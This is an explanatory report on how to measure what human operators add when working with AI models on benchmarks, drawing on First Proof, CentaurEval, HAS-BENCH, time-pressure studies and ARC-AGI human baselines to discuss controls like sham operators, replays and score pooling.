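First Proof is a test of whether AI systems can prove statements from current mathematical research. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten questions that they had already answered in unpublished proofs of about five pages or less. Anyone could try them for about a week before the answers came out. The organisers wanted to know what AI could do "without an expert in the loop" (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*), and they asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible. The rules disallowed human mathematical input or prodding, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

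The organisers had tested leading public models, giving each model one attempt and no follow-up messages, though they expected that interaction would "coax" out better answers. The first two columns below describe who ran the models and how. The results come mostly from Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

| Who ran the models | Human involvement | Correct, of ten |
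|---|---|---|
| Organisers, with public models | One prompt, no retries | 2 |
| Amateurs and mathematicians, with public models | Varied | 1 more |
| OpenAI, with an internal model | Suggestions, feedback and choice of attempts | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, with its Aletheia agent | None, according to Google | 6, one of them disputed |

OpenAI and Google together solved about eight of the ten problems, at least partially. They may have had better models or better software around those models, but undisclosed human input could also explain the result.

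In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company describes "limited human supervision" of the model. Each kind of involvement could have raised the score in a different way:

| What OpenAI did | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising | People picked a strategy and carried it into a new attempt |
| Asked for parts of some proofs to be expanded or clarified after expert feedback | The feedback may have identified a step that needed work |
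| Passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style | A second model may have found errors |
| Chose the best of a few attempts on some problems | People picked among finished candidates |
| Used successive versions of a model during training | Later attempts may have come from a better model |

Choosing among attempts can raise a score substantially. A model with a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems would solve two on average with one attempt at each. If an expert could always recognise a correct proof among four independent attempts, the average would be about six. The real effect was probably smaller, because problems differ in difficulty and experts can miss errors. For example, OpenAI at first thought its proof of the second problem was likely correct, then withdrew that judgement. But a rise from two to five doesn't require any human mathematical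 ideas.

Better records could have narrowed the explanations. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's researchers did not keep clear transcripts. OpenAI later added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate its manual interactions, but a simulation can't show what a particular message contributed. The company acknowledged that its process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

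Other participants besides OpenAI also involved people. Several outside submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. In Scientific American, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could distinguish the human contribution to such work from the AI's.

Some of that human involvement contained very little mathematics. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos describe repeatedly sending the model two main messages. They asked it to brainstorm and have several agents try different approaches when it was stuck, and to audit its work ruthlessly when it gave a purported proof. They believed they had solved two of the ten problems this way, subject to further checking. They also found that models could often detect errors in proofs of problems the models couldn't solve themselves, and recommended automating much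 of the back-and-forth.

### The second batch, without operators

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the models themselves because they wanted "total clarity about prompts and human interaction" (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They accepted only publicly available models, or harnesses that used them. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further interaction. Thirty mathematicians refereed the proofs without knowing which system had produced them. A proof passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

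| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot, from UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus, from Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Together the systems solved seven problems. The harnesses did some of what operators had done in February, having other models check the main model's work and pushing it to keep going, which Abouzaid describes as "making the AI persist" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro missed, while Moonshot solved the same five as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at 41 times the cost. Persistence without a human operator can therefore lead to more solved problems, but it doesn't always.

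People still influenced the results through the code and prompts they wrote in advance. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the ETH team tuned its system on problems from other mathematicians. OpenAI supplied a prompt that told its model to work very hard and not stop until it had a complete proof. But the organisers published the problems only after the test, so the teams could not add ideas for particular problems. Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in the first batch.

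Retries still complicated the comparison between ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and ProofCouncil. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its proof of the sixth problem in a separate retry, while ProofCouncil returned nothing on that problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too, which would have widened its lead from one problem to two. Even a test without operators therefore needs a fixed rule for failed runs.

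The referees' reports also suggest how much an operator could have changed. Two unsolved problems had proofs that needed major revisions. A referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and perhaps a week to fix everything in one of these proofs, on von Neumann algebras. In a live session, the expert could make those repairs, and the team score would rise by one problem, just as it would if the model had solved it alone.

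A much shorter contribution can matter as much. The third problem was to determine when a weighted sum of random yes-or-no variables reaches its mean with at least a certain probability. The mathematicians who set it thought the most important step was noticing a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a partly solved problem about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil's answer passed without this connection, which an operator could have pointed out in one sentence, and so it also lacked a published result that would have extended it.

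The first batch can show that people and models together produced correct proofs, and the second shows what systems can do without an operator. Neither shows how much the people add. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't show this either, because the problems, models and grading all changed. To measure the human contribution, researchers would need to run the same model on the same problems with and without operators.

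### Four levels of human involvement in coding

CentaurEval comes closer to that comparison. Luo and colleagues tested four levels of human involvement on coding tasks drawn from the same templates. Each of the 45 participants did two tasks alone and two with Copilot. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4. A program passed only if it succeeded on every test, including efficiency tests.

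| Level of involvement | Tasks passed | 95% confidence interval | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% | 19.2% |
| Copilot, with a researcher fixing procedural failures | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% | 30.1% |
| People alone | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% | 33.5% |
| People with Copilot | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% | 50.3% |

The level with procedural help is the most useful control for steering. The researcher could get a stalled run moving again but couldn't help with the logic or meaning of the task. Comparing this level with free collaboration therefore excludes the benefit of rescuing a stalled run and leaves a gap of 28 points. That gap includes more than steering, because participants could also write code themselves and passed 18.89% of tasks with no AI. Isolating steering would take a fifth level, at which people can send messages to Copilot but can't edit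 the code.

Extra attempts probably explain little of the gap. With procedural help, Copilot's coverage over ten attempts was only 4.22%. Ten attempts would use about 5 million tokens per task, more than twice what the human-AI teams used. But Luo and colleagues had selected tasks that models almost always fail, which keeps the coverage figure low. The average share of tests passed was also slightly lower with ten attempts than with one, which shouldn't happen if the best attempt counts.

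The best hint that people and Copilot achieved something together comes from the hardest tasks. People passed 6.7% of these alone and 23.3% with Copilot, while Copilot with procedural help passed 2.0%. The team rate is well above the other two combined. However, people made 30 attempts in each condition, so these rates represent two successes alone and seven with Copilot.

### Tasks that human input made worse

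An operator's messages can also lead a model away from a right answer. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, looked for such cases by varying human involvement across five levels, from none to continuous control, in 397 tasks ranging from airline bookings to coding and research proposals. The benchmark also separates clarification, which supplies missing information, from feedback, which comments on a draft, and control, which approves, blocks or overrides an action. Another model, GPT-4.1, simulated the humans, so the results concern the effects of different messages more than the abilities of real people.

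Wu and colleagues tested three of the levels on the coding and research tasks, with GPT-4.1 also acting as the agent:

| | No human input | Equal partnership | Human volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 115 tasks | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research, 30 tasks | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

After the move from equal partnership to volunteered information, the agent solved 27 tasks it had previously failed but failed 13 it had previously solved. In research, it gained eight tasks and lost seven, so 15 results changed for a net gain of one. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures to input that came too early, repeated what the agent already knew, or distracted it. The simulated user gave predefined information at a fixed point in the conversation, whereas a real operator might have noticed that the agent didn't need it.

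Some of those changes may have been due to chance, because each task had only one run per level. Running the same level twice would probably also rescue some tasks and break others. The coding result, 19 rescued and six broken, would be unlikely if rescues and breakages were equally probable (*p* ≈ 0.015 on a sign test). The research result is about what chance alone would produce. Researchers would have to run each version many times to identify messages that reliably do harm.

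Wu and colleagues sorted the tasks into six types and tried each of the three kinds of human input separately. In five of the six types, the best single kind did better than all three together, though some of the differences were small. On tasks that required repeated checking, for instance, feedback alone recovered 31% of the tasks that the agent had failed without help, clarification alone 14%, and all three together 24%. Wu and colleagues did not run the agent a second time without human input, so some of these recoveries might have happened anyway.

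### A sham operator

A sham operator measures how much a model improves when someone merely keeps the conversation going. Researchers can set up this control as follows:

1. Before the study, write a list of messages that contain no information about any item, such as "try again" and "check your work".
2. Record how many messages each real operator sends on each item and how many tokens the model uses.
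3. Give the same item to a fresh run of the same model and send it the same number of messages from the list, on a fixed schedule.
4. Save all the candidates from both conversations and have the same independent picker choose one from each set.
5. Compare both coverage and the final scores.

Suppose the operators in case B of the invented benchmark got all 28 of their added answers by messaging the model. If the sham operator gets 11 right on the same 60 items, the content and timing of the real messages account for about 17 of the 28. The same picker should choose which attempt to submit in both conditions, because otherwise a real operator may score higher just by choosing a better attempt.

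The main weakness is that even "try again" can carry information. A real operator usually sends it after a wrong answer and stops after a right one, so the model can infer that its last answer was probably wrong. Sending it on a schedule removes that information but may lead the model to abandon a correct answer. Saving every candidate preserves that answer, but the rest of the conversation may still build on a mistake.

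Deciding which messages have no content is also hard. Armstrong and colleagues' request for a ruthless audit would work for almost any proof, but it is still advice about method. They also told their model not to use references from 2026, after it found a suspicious write-up that might have come from another participant. That instruction contained no mathematics, but it depended on human judgement about a particular source. Researchers could test how much general advice matters by comparing a sham operator that only says "try again" with one that also gives such advice.

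### Replaying the operator's messages

A replay tests whether the operator's messages would help again:

1. Save every message in order, with the exact model version, settings and tools.
2. Start a fresh run on the same item and send the operator's messages in the same order, whatever the model replies.
3. Repeat this many times, and do the same with the sham messages.
4. Compare how often each set of messages leads to a correct answer.

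If the operator's messages lead to a correct answer in 60% of runs and the sham messages do so in 15%, the operator probably supplied something useful. If both rates are 15%, the original success may have been luck, or the operator may have adapted well to replies that don't recur in the new runs.

That adaptation is the main problem with a full replay. A message such as "your second lemma is false" makes no sense if the new run has no second lemma, or if its second lemma is true. Replaying the message could even make the new run worse, so the control may underestimate a skilled operator.

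Researchers can reduce the problem by branching the original conversation. They keep everything before one of the operator's messages, then generate many continuations with that message and many with "try again" in its place. If 12 of 20 continuations succeed with the real message and 5 of 20 with the substitute, the message appears to raise the success rate by 35 percentage points. That difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level (*p* ≈ 0.054 on Fisher's exact test), so a study would need many continuations or many items. Branching at one message also misses the benefit of a plan that works only over several messages.

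A successful replay doesn't prove that the idea was the operator's own. OpenAI's researchers suggested strategies that had seemed fruitful in the model's earlier attempts. Replaying such a suggestion might help a great deal, even though the model came up with the strategy and the person only picked it. Researchers therefore need the earlier attempts as well as the final conversation. They also need continued access to the same model, which is hard to get if the model was still in training.

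### Coding transcripts for who had the idea

Transcript coding looks directly for ideas that the human stated first:

1. Collect all the conversations, including abandoned attempts and chats with other models.
2. Have experts list the ideas that the submitted answer depends on.
3. Remove the speakers' names and put all the messages into the same format.
4. Have at least two other experts independently mark where each idea first appears.
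5. Reveal who wrote each message, then report how often the coders agreed and how many essential ideas came first from the human.

*A First Proof Sprint* (2026) has the kind of record needed to tell whether a person added reasoning or only picked answers. It reproduces parts of a roughly 48-hour dialogue between a person, two instances of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and marks the points where the strategy changed. In the opening prompts, the person chooses a problem and suggests reference sites but gives no proof steps. However, the annotations are not blind, and an idea in the excerpts may have appeared earlier in a part that was left out.

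Some researchers already report human contributions in more detail. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), for example, has a section on human interventions. An AI agent produced the main theoretical answer with no human input after the initial prompt. The researchers then decided to look for an explicit counterexample, which the agent's earlier runs had not produced. They gave the agent a one-line goal, and it found a 128-bit example in its first turn. After they asked for smaller examples, the search reached a ten-bit one. A coder could credit the people with the decision to search and the agent with the construction, which is more informative than calling the result a collaboration.

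Blinding is difficult because people and models write differently. A short, informal question among pages of polished mathematics probably came from the operator. Researchers could have a model rewrite every message in a uniform style, but the rewriting might add or remove an idea.

The more serious weakness is that whoever states an idea first may not have caused the success. When the operator states it, the model might have produced the same idea in its next reply. Conversely, an operator can ask a leading question, such as whether a sum resembles a known conjecture, and let the model state the full connection. Coders who look only for complete ideas would then credit the model. A branched replay can test whether the model would have succeeded without the question, but it can't determine whether the operator got the idea from a paper, a colleague or an earlier model answer that is missing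 from the record.

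## How much time the operators have

Recognising a correct candidate might take an operator a minute, while working out the answer from scratch might take an hour. With two minutes per item, few operators can add anything, so their score mostly reflects picking, even if they could have contributed a lot with more time. With an hour, they can solve many items without the model and then click the matching candidate, which raises their pick rate even if they are no better at judging the model's answers. A baseline with a single time limit can't separate operators' ability from the effect of the limit.

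### Operator minutes and model computation

An operator who talks to a model for an hour usually sees more attempts than one who talks to it for ten minutes, so a longer session may raise the score only by increasing coverage.

Frozen candidates remove this problem. The model finishes before the clock starts, so researchers can vary the operator's time without changing the computation. To vary only the computation, they can give every operator ten minutes and show some of them four candidates and others 16. In a live conversation, they can cap the model's tokens and stop the clock while the model generates a reply. Operators can keep thinking while the clock is stopped, so the screen should hide the item until the reply appears.

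Studies also differ in what they count as working time. *PaperBench* included the time when participants' machines ran experiments unattended, for example overnight. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning, counted only the minutes people were actively working. Someone who works for two hours and then leaves an experiment running for ten more has spent 12 hours by the first rule and two by the second.

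### The same benchmark at three time limits

Suppose six groups of operators work on the invented benchmark of 200 items. They all see the same frozen candidate answers, which cover 70% of the items. Three groups can only pick from these, and the other three can also write their own answers.

| Minutes per item | Pick-only | Own answers allowed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 57% | −2 |
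| 10 | 62% | 66% | +4 |
| 60 | 63% | 72% | +9 |

The pick-only operators reach a pick rate of 84% within two minutes and only 90% after an hour. The groups that can write answers improve by 15 points between the two time limits. A researcher who tested only the two-minute limit would conclude that letting operators write answers does slight harm, while one who tested only the one-hour limit would report a gain of 9 points.

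Each difference is the additions minus the lost picks, so operators with two minutes could have added answers and still have a difference of −2. They might add 3 points and lose 5, perhaps because some start on a solution and run out of time to compare the candidates. Operators with an hour score 72%, which is above coverage, so at least 4 of their 144 correct answers must be additions. The real number is probably higher. If they got no more covered items right than the pick-only group, which got 126, they added at least 18.

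These scores can't show whether the candidates helped anyone find the added answers. Operators with an hour and no candidates might have solved the same items, so the design needs groups that work without the model at each time limit. The table also doesn't show how the model would do with more computation, since every row uses the same candidates.

Chance could also explain part of the differences. If each group gives one answer per item and the answers are independent, each difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so even the +9 difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level. The change from −2 to +9 has a standard error of about 7 points. A real study would need several operators per item.

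### Novices with up to 13 hours

In an uplift study published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave people much more time than most studies do and recorded how their answers changed. One arm had only the internet and the other also had language models. Ten people without a technical background alternated between the arms over two months, answering multiple-choice and short written questions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each and stayed in one arm. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

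The assisted novices could use several models at once, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through. Once an hour, they could also ask Gemini Deep Research to search the web and write a report. These models are all from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what novices could do with current ones.

The assisted novices' adjusted accuracy was about three and a half times that of the internet-only group. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the odds ratio. The models still often did better without the novices. On one multiple-choice test with a 90-minute limit, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while the assisted novices scored 0.253. Even with plenty of time, then, people got less out of the models than a single direct question did.

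Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best guess and their confidence in it. The assisted group's scores rose during the session on most of the benchmarks, while the internet-only group's barely changed. Extra time apparently did little for these novices without a model. But the rise could have come from seeing more candidate answers, comparing the models' answers, or understanding the question better. The study's platform logged most of the conversations, so researchers could probably check whether each best guess had already appeared in a model's reply. They would still miss most of the quick picks, because an operator can pick an answer long before the first checkpoint at 30 minutes.

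The 13-hour task was an exception. Assisted novices scored 0.534 and unassisted novices 0.582, not a significant difference, and the assisted group's scores fell slightly over time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models helped less because everyone had received a key paper at the start. The 13 hours were also divided into a two-hour reading period and six separately timed parts. Later scores came from different questions, so the decline doesn't show that extra time made the assisted group perform worse.

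Time limits also complicate the comparison with experts. Novices with language models beat experts without them on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, by 0.413 to 0.310 on one. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Time alone can't explain the assisted novices' score of 0.413, because novices without models scored only 0.104 on that test with the same time limit. The experts might have matched the assisted novices if they had had another hour.

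### Relying on the model under time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 316 people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Some saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, and others saw no timer. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 0.70, counting half a point for an acceptable but inferior medicine. The AI was not a language model. In the table, each arrow goes from the figure without the timer to the figure with it.

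| Help from the AI | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Wrong or inferior advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, the timer roughly doubled the apparent benefit of the AI, raising the lead of people with advice over people without it from 11 points to 23. But the lead of people with advice over the AI alone shrank from 7 points to 4. A benchmark study with a tight time limit could therefore report a large uplift from the model when people contribute least.

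Time matters even when people have less than half a minute. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class while showing them a simple statistical model's predictions. On eight of the 36 questions, the researchers reversed a correct prediction to see whether people would notice. People rejected the false prediction 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejected a false prediction got the question right, so in this report's terms the addition rate on these questions rose by 19 percentage points. However, the researchers had chosen questions on which people were likely to know better. On the other questions, people disagreed with the model only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit.

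A larger experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people, was less encouraging about time as a remedy. They hid three useful facts from the AI and gave each question an equal amount of time, a random amount, or more time when the AI's confidence was low. A fourth group had the confidence-based limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. The teams in all four groups scored between 61.0% and 61.9%. People working alone also scored 61.9%, and the AI scored 60%.

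The most informative questions were those the AI got wrong with low confidence. People working alone for 25 seconds got 61.8% of these right, while people who had the same time but saw the AI's prediction got 37.5%. More time did not undo the effect of seeing a wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 43.8% in the group that was also shown the AI's confidence as the reason for the longer limit.

The evidence from pathology is weaker. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an index of reliance on AI advice, from 0 to 1, that averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, over 280 assessments each. But Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people who had already given a first answer usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise it. Studies that collect pre-advice answers should therefore set separate time limits for the first answer and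 the revision.

### Time with a language model, and when it arrives

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a water-contamination dispute and asked them to write an essay recommending a decision. The researchers gave them either 10 or 30 minutes and let them use GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. The score was mostly a count of valid arguments from a fixed list, so the researchers could check whether each argument had appeared in GPT-4o's replies. Arguments that had not appeared there are roughly equivalent to added answers.

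| GPT-4o available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Increase in arguments absent from its replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.28 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 0.07 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.80 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.10 |

People given 10 minutes did best when they had GPT-4o from the start, while those given 30 minutes did best when they started without it. The overall reversal was statistically significant, but the differences between the four 30-minute groups were not, so it is less certain that early access hurt performance in the longer sessions.

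The last column suggests why the extra 20 minutes helped some people more than others. Those who started alone used the time to find their own arguments, while those who started with GPT-4o hardly did. People who had GPT-4o for the first third of the time spent as long without it as people who had it for the last third, so the order mattered as well as the number of minutes. In a benchmark study, operators who see candidates immediately might also add little, even with an hour to spare, and the +9 in the invented table could disappear.

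The experiment also shows that model output grows with operator time. Among people with constant access, GPT-4o's replies contained an average of 3.52 valid arguments in 10 minutes and 6.73 in 30. These people's essay scores rose by only 1.22 points, and they used only a small part of the additional correct material.

### Hard and soft limits

Zhi and colleagues used a hard limit, moving participants to the next page when the time ran out. Swaroop and colleagues used a soft limit for each puzzle. Their timer turned red at zero and counted into negative numbers, but people could keep working. A soft limit, like the four hours in AppSci-Bench, lets someone who is nearly done finish, but operators may then differ in how long they work as well as in ability.

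To measure the effect of time, researchers have to assign time limits at random. If they instead compare operators who happened to work longer with those who finished quickly, extra time can look harmful even when it helps, because hard items take longer and more often end in a wrong answer. Under a strict limit, operators also need to keep their current best guess in an answer box. Otherwise the software will mark a half-finished answer as a failure even when the operator already had a good guess.

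Each operator should probably work under only one time limit. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks. After people had worked under time pressure, they kept working quickly when the timer was gone.

Choosing the longest limit is also difficult. *Think Fast* collected 733 attempts at its problems and used only the 495 correct ones to estimate how long people need. That is reasonable for timing a successful solution, but a limit set at the average of such times would stop many slower people who would have succeeded.

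### Answers at checkpoints

Researchers can give operators an hour and record their current answer after 2, 10 and 60 minutes, instead of recruiting a separate group for each time limit. Comparing each answer with the frozen candidates shows when an operator moved from a wrong candidate to a correct answer of their own, or abandoned a correct pick.

An answer at the two-minute checkpoint can differ from one given under a two-minute limit, because someone who expects to have an hour may spend the first two minutes reading the question. In PaperBench, human scores rose slowly in the first hours, perhaps because people were still trying to understand the paper. As with a pre-advice answer, recording an early guess may also make operators reluctant to change it. A small extra group with a real two-minute limit would show how large the difference is.

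Checkpoints work for models too. PaperBench saved o1's work every hour and graded it at several points up to 36 hours. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) plots the best score each run had reached so far, averaged across runs. Using the best score so far makes sense when an agent can measure its own progress on validation data. It would be misleading for people answering exam questions, because an operator who had the right answer at 10 minutes and later replaced it with a wrong one would still get credit. Human checkpoints should use the operator's current answer.

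### Operators who stop early

Many operators will finish before the limit, and researchers should count their last answers at the later checkpoints. Suppose 66% of answers in the invented study are right after 10 minutes. The half of the operators who stop then have 80% right. The other half have 52% right at that point and 64% after an hour. If the researchers graphed only the operators still working, accuracy would appear to fall from 66% to 64%. Including the final answers of those who stopped, it rises to 72%.

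People who are required to stay for a fixed time may not keep thinking throughout. Rastogi and colleagues didn't let participants move on until the time ran out, yet only 15 of the 47 said they had frequently used all of it. Zhang and colleagues let people stop if they had made no substantive progress since the last checkpoint. This avoids paying for idle time, but a novice may give up just before a breakthrough or fail to see that a confident answer is wrong.

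Models also stop early. In PaperBench, o1 averaged 13.2% when it could end its own run within a 12-hour limit. When the researchers removed that option and changed the prompts, it averaged 24.4%. Comparing a team that has to work for the full hour with a model that can quit after five minutes would exaggerate the human contribution.

### Pay that rewards speed

If a study pays $2 per item, an operator who picks a candidate answer after two minutes earns $60 an hour, and one who spends an hour solving the item earns $2. Such a study would probably find few added answers at any time limit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid bonuses both for success and for finishing faster than other people. Those incentives suit a study of how quickly professionals can do a task, but in a team baseline they would encourage operators to accept the first plausible candidate.

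Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 or $50 an hour, and the participants answering written questions mostly had no performance bonus. This gave them little reason to cheat, but also little financial reason to keep looking for a better answer. Paying for the assigned time and adding a bonus for each correct answer, with nothing extra for speed, would be better for measuring what operators can add. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires reports with a human baseline to state at least how much time participants were allowed. It also asks for their incentives and the time they spent on a typical question. Readers need all three to judge whether operators had the time and a reason to do more than pick an answer.

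## How many operators there are and how their answers are combined

Operators with the same time limit and the same pay still differ in ability, so a baseline depends on how many of them a study recruits and how researchers turn their answers into one number. The same operator pool can yield four scores:

- the average operator, the mean of the individual scores;
- the best operator, the highest individual score;
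- the plurality answer, the most common answer to each item, marked as if one person had given it;
- the union, the share of items that at least one operator got right.

Suppose three operators answer all 200 items of the invented benchmark and get 144, 132 and 120 right. All three are right on 90 items, exactly two on 45, and exactly one on 36. If the plurality answer counts as wrong whenever fewer than two people are right, the scores are:

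| Score | Items right | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Average operator | 132 | 66% |
| Best operator | 144 | 72% |
| Plurality answer | 135 | 67.5% |
| Union | 171 | 85.5% |

The average estimates what another operator of the same kind would score. The plurality answer, which Shi and colleagues used for their committees, is usable in practice because it needs no answer key. The union requires a key to choose whose answer to take, so it is an oracle picker applied to people's answers instead of a model's.

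If *m* operators make independent errors and each is right with probability *p*, their union follows Lorge and Solomon's formula for groups, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. If each operator is right 20% of the time, the union is 49% for three operators and 89% for ten. A union of ten people should therefore be compared with a model's pass@10, not its first answer.

Taking the union of operators' answers also distorts the split between picked and added answers. If ten operators click at random among four candidates, one of which is correct, at least one operator will pick it 94% of the time. The pool then appears to have an excellent pick rate even though nobody read the item. Similarly, if each operator independently solves 10% of the uncovered items, the pool's addition rate is 65%. Researchers can avoid this by computing both rates for each operator and then averaging across operators.

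The choice of score matters even with two people. In AppSci-Bench, the better of the two attempts beat the model on more tasks than their mean did.

### Eight teams of mathematicians

The research group Epoch AI reported both an average and a union for FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. About forty people, both exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, competed at MIT in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The teams could use the internet but not generative AI, so this was a purely human baseline. The average and union can be calculated the same way for people who work with a model.

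The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Eight of the 23 problems, or about 35%, were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 5, or 22%, which was more than the average team but fewer than the teams combined. That comparison is out of date, since o4-mini dates from 2025 and much stronger models have replaced it, but the difference between the teams' average and combined scores is still instructive.

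With eight teams averaging 19%, the formula predicts a union of 1 − 0.81⁸, or 81%, which would be about 19 problems instead of 8. It also predicts that two independent teams would have reached about 35%.

The prediction fails because the teams' errors were correlated. When one team failed to solve a problem, the others usually failed too. Differences in difficulty could explain all of this, without any other shared blind spots. If 15 problems were too hard for every team and each team had a 55% chance on each of the other eight, the average would be 19% and the union would be almost exactly 35%.

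Neither score is an ideal baseline. The average probably understates what a fully staffed team could do, because Epoch AI had wanted every team to include experts in all four advanced fields (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory), but none did. The union, however, gives people eight attempts and the model only one. Epoch's estimate for these problems was between the two scores, at 20% to 30%.

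The competition also had a larger share of the hardest problems, 70% compared with 40% in the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raised the average team's score to about 30% and the share of problems solved by at least one team to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, though it had scored only 19% on the full benchmark, so Epoch doubted the method.

Operators who use the same model will probably make more correlated errors than these teams did, because they see similar candidate answers. A persuasive but wrong rationale can mislead most of the pool. The union then grows more slowly as operators are added, and the plurality answer corrects fewer individual mistakes.

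### The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The human scores for the two versions measure different things.

Two people attempted the private tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI and individually scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). For the public tasks, *H-ARC* (2024) reports a union score, which counts a task as solved if at least one of about ten randomly assigned online participants solved it. That score was 98.8%, and the paper notes that a larger pool would probably have raised it.

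The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is closer to a union. ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on about 400 members of the public and kept a task only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. If a task had several test grids, solving one was enough. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the bar as "two people in two attempts or less" and says that nine or ten people attempted each task on average. The 100% therefore follows from how ARC Prize selected the tasks, and the typical tester did much worse:

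| Human figure for ARC-AGI-2 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two testers solved, at least in part |
| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged by task |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids |
| 53% or lower | Estimated average on the semi-private tasks, used to rank models |

The first three figures come from Chollet and colleagues. The last comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. It takes a figure of about 4.8 solvers per semi-private task from a chart in their report and divides it by the nine or ten people who tried each task. The post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on those tasks.

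Requiring two solvers protects against a single lucky guess, but it doesn't guarantee that a task is easy for people. If one person in nine can solve a task, a group of nine testers will include at least two solvers 26% of the time. ARC Prize started with more than 1,400 tasks, so some that are too hard for most people probably met the requirement.

The average may also understate what people can do. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 per task solved, so the most profitable strategy, as the forum post notes, was to abandon hard tasks quickly and look for easier ones.

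Whether a model has beaten people on ARC-AGI-2 depends on which human score it is compared with. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 90.4%, which is far above the average tester's score but below the panel's 100%.

Chollet and colleagues interpret the combined results of computer programs more cautiously. In a 2020 competition on the first version, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one entry. They concluded that nearly half of the tasks might be vulnerable to brute-force search, not that software had reached 49%. The combined results of several people likewise show which items at least one of them can solve, but not how well any one person performs.

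### How ARC-AGI-3 sets its human reference

The third version consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that ten people tried each game and it considered only games that at least two of them fully solved.

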